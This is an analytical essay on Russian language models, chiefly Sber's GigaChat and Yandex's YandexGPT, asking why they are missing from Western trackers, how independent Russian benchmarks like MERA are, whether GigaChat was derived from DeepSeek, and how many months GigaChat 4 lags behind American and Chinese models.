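Web searches on December 6, 2026 found no entry for GigaChat or for YandexGPT, the model family of the Russian internet company Yandex, in Epoch AI's catalogue, the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index or Arena's ranking. This is weaker evidence than a check of the full data because searches can miss individual rows in a large table, and Epoch's catalogue could well contain an older Russian model.

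GigaChat 4 was only ten days old at the time of the search, and Epoch allows two weeks for adding even a major model. The apparent absence of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which had been out for five months, is more informative.

None of these trackers appears to have explained why Russian models are missing, if they are. Sanctions are a documented obstacle, but they haven't been shown to be the reason. Sber is under US blocking sanctions, and Faisal advises anyone in the United States to check the rules before downloading or using the weights. An American tracker might decide that adding one more model isn't worth getting legal advice. But sanctions are a poor explanation for a model's absence from a catalogue, since cataloguing it only requires recording published facts.

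The models are also inconvenient to run. GigaChat 4 needs two servers with eight H100s each, even in its 8-bit version. Sber's instructions for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra told users to first fetch proposed changes to SGLang and vLLM, two common programs for running models. Most trackers would rather pay a hosting company than do this themselves. LLM Reference's *Gigachat (Sberbank)*, a page in a small catalogue, covered 25 GigaChat models on November 27 but didn't link to any provider's prices for them.

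Lack of interest is a plausible reason. The main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 1,308 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. At least one outsider has worked with the weights. *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* describes how its author compressed them to a lower precision. This confirms that people can obtain the model, but it doesn't show how good the model is. Language is a less likely reason, because GigaChat 4 supports English as well as Russian.

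YandexGPT is harder for a tracker to include. According to systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*, Yandex published the weights of an earlier research model, YaLM-100B, in 2022, but offers YandexGPT through its own products and Yandex Cloud's public API. It is unclear whether an American tracker could easily open and pay for an account.

### Who runs the Russian tests

MERA tests models in Russian, and its history shows why the person who reports a score matters. In March 2025, Sber announced that GigaChat 2 MAX ranked first on MERA and outperformed DeepSeek-V3 on several measures, according to Lokmat Times' *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0* (2025). A few months later, the GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) gave these totals for the March version of the model:

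| Model or group | MERA total, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 0.852 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 |

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, put the Russian model sixth. Sber's claim to be first could have been true when it was announced, since rivals may have joined the ranking or improved their scores afterward. The scores were close, and all of these models are now old.

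MERA isn't fully independent of Sber. Alena Fenogenova, first author of the paper that introduced the benchmark, also co-wrote *GigaChat Family*. Developers can also submit results for their own models. The GigaChat team submitted the programming results in MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), which gives an overall score of 0.361. The MERA team itself ran the tests reported in MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max*, which covers an older model. On a test of real Java projects, the older model passed 34% of tasks and the newer one 29%. The newer model was better at judging whether code was correct, scoring 73% against 68%. The two teams may have used different settings, so the lower Java score may not reflect a real decline.

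Russia also has a counterpart to Arena called LLM Arena, which describes itself as an open crowdsourcing platform for evaluating models in Russian. Sber's table gives GigaChat 3.5 Ultra a "Ru LLM Arena" score of 62.9, slightly below DeepSeek V3.2's 63.6. Since this is one of the scores "vs GPT-5", it probably comes from Sber's own comparison on similar requests, not from the judgments of the site's visitors.

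The closest thing to an outside test of GigaChat was an exam at Skoltech, a Russian technical university. Its professors wrote 500 new questions on nine areas of computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9% correctly, according to Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026). After a second step, the examiners gave it a 4, or "good". Because the questions were new, this is better evidence than another public benchmark. But the score means little until other models take the same exam, since 76.9% would be very good if DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78% and poor if it scored 95%. Skoltech published the result in March, so it doesn't cover GigaChat 3.5 Ultra or GigaChat 4.

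The evidence on YandexGPT is older and narrower. In February 2025, it ranked first of 22 systems for English-to-Russian translation in the DiBiMT study, according to www1.ru's *YandexGPT Tops Global Translation Quality Rankings* (2025). It beat Google Translate, ChatGPT and DeepL, but a translation ranking is weak evidence of its ability in programming or science. The GigaChat team complained in its 2025 paper that Yandex disclosed too little about how it trained and designed its models. GigaChat is a competitor, but outsiders trying to estimate YandexGPT's training compute would face the same lack of information.

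### Did GigaChat start from DeepSeek?

*A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (Duo:Uno, 2025), a post that the forum LessWrong rejected, alleged that GigaChat 3 was a modified DeepSeek V3. The post relied on the model's architecture and answers and did not compare the weights. A shared architecture shows only that Sber borrowed a published design. Sber says on its own page for the models, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* (Salute Developers), that it trained them from scratch and without foreign base weights.

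Comparing the two models' weights could settle most of the question. Both sets are public, but nobody appears to have published a comparison. Sber has also published training checkpoints for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and GigaChat 4. If the checkpoints go back far enough, outsiders could check these newer models without Sber's help.

Sber still borrows from DeepSeek's designs, which is normal. Sber's press release describes GigaChat 4's architecture as proprietary, but 16 of the model's 64 attention layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method for picking out the relevant parts of a long text.

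### Is Russia "not even a contender"?

Three weeks after Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, the economist Aleksei Kiselev argued in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) that Russia is not competitive in AI. He blames weak property rights, sanctions, the war in Ukraine and the emigration of specialists. He notes that shares in VK, the company behind Russia's main social network, lost more than 80% of their value in five years, and that research spending as a share of GDP has barely changed since 2010.

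Kiselev gives no benchmark scores and describes GigaChat only as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. His evidence is relevant to whether Russian companies can keep up over the next decade, since they need money, engineers and chips. It can't show how good their models are now, because a state bank can build a strong model in a stagnant economy if the government is willing to pay for it.

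Two earlier critics did use test results. In *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, Dubow (2025) observed that GigaChat MAX reached 80% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than a year after American models. Clark read the 2025 paper's scores and concluded that Russia wouldn't be competitive at the frontier if GigaChat was typical of the country's models. That condition matters because Clark had no comparable results for Yandex. Both critics relied on scores that Sber published itself, which weakens their criticism less than it would weaken a favorable claim, because Sber had no reason to make its own model look bad.

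The absence of Russian models from foreign rankings adds almost no support to these arguments. South Korea had no model in Epoch's ECI data either, even though Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world at the time.

### How far behind is GigaChat 4?

Sber's own scores allow a rough estimate of how far Russia's models lag. Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to pass 80% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, scoring 80.9%, according to *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards* (2025). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 80.6% at its launch in April 2026 (skeptiklog, 2026). GigaChat 4 reached 80.9% a year after Claude. On this test, Russia was about 12 months behind the United States and seven months behind China.

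The test may overstate GigaChat's performance. When CAISI ran its own test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 74% instead of the reported 80.6%. If GigaChat 4's score fell by as much in an outside test, it would also be about 74%, and the model's lag would be longer.

Another estimate relies on Sber's claim that GigaChat 4 belongs in the same group as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In August, Epoch AI rated the April version of DeepSeek's model at 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which was then a year old. If GigaChat 4 is equally good, it lagged by 15 to 16 months at release. DeepSeek revised V4 Pro in August, and Epoch rated that version about 5.5 points higher in September. If Sber meant the revised version, the lag would be closer to 11 months.

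Both estimates favor GigaChat 4 because they leave out its poor results on HLE and DeepSWE. A lag of about a year is therefore near the low end of what the evidence supports, and the real lag could be much longer.

Russia almost certainly has a very large open-weight model, since anyone can download it. Sber's own results put this model far behind a smaller DeepSeek model on two hard tests, so it very likely trails the best American and Chinese models, though the length of the lag is uncertain. Sber's claim to lead in Russian dialogue is plausible but untested. GigaChat 4 is the best Russian model with published scores on recent international tests, but Yandex may have a better one, and no public evidence sets an upper limit on the capabilities of unreleased Russian models.

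The easiest improvement would require no new testing. If Epoch's index (ECI) includes SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, HLE and DeepSWE, Epoch could calculate a provisional rating for GigaChat 4 from the scores in Sber's technical report. All four scores fall between 10% and 90%, the range Epoch requires, and Epoch already uses some developers' own scores.

A real test would cost little more. The 16 H100s that GigaChat 4 needs would cost $768 a day at $2 an hour per chip, the price DeepSeek assumed in its accounts. A university in a country that doesn't sanction Sber could write 500 new questions, each in English and Russian, and give them to GigaChat 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. If the models scored around 77%, as GigaChat did at Skoltech, the test would reliably detect a gap of more than about five points. The English results would help date GigaChat's general ability,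 and the Russian results would test the claim Sber makes most confidently.
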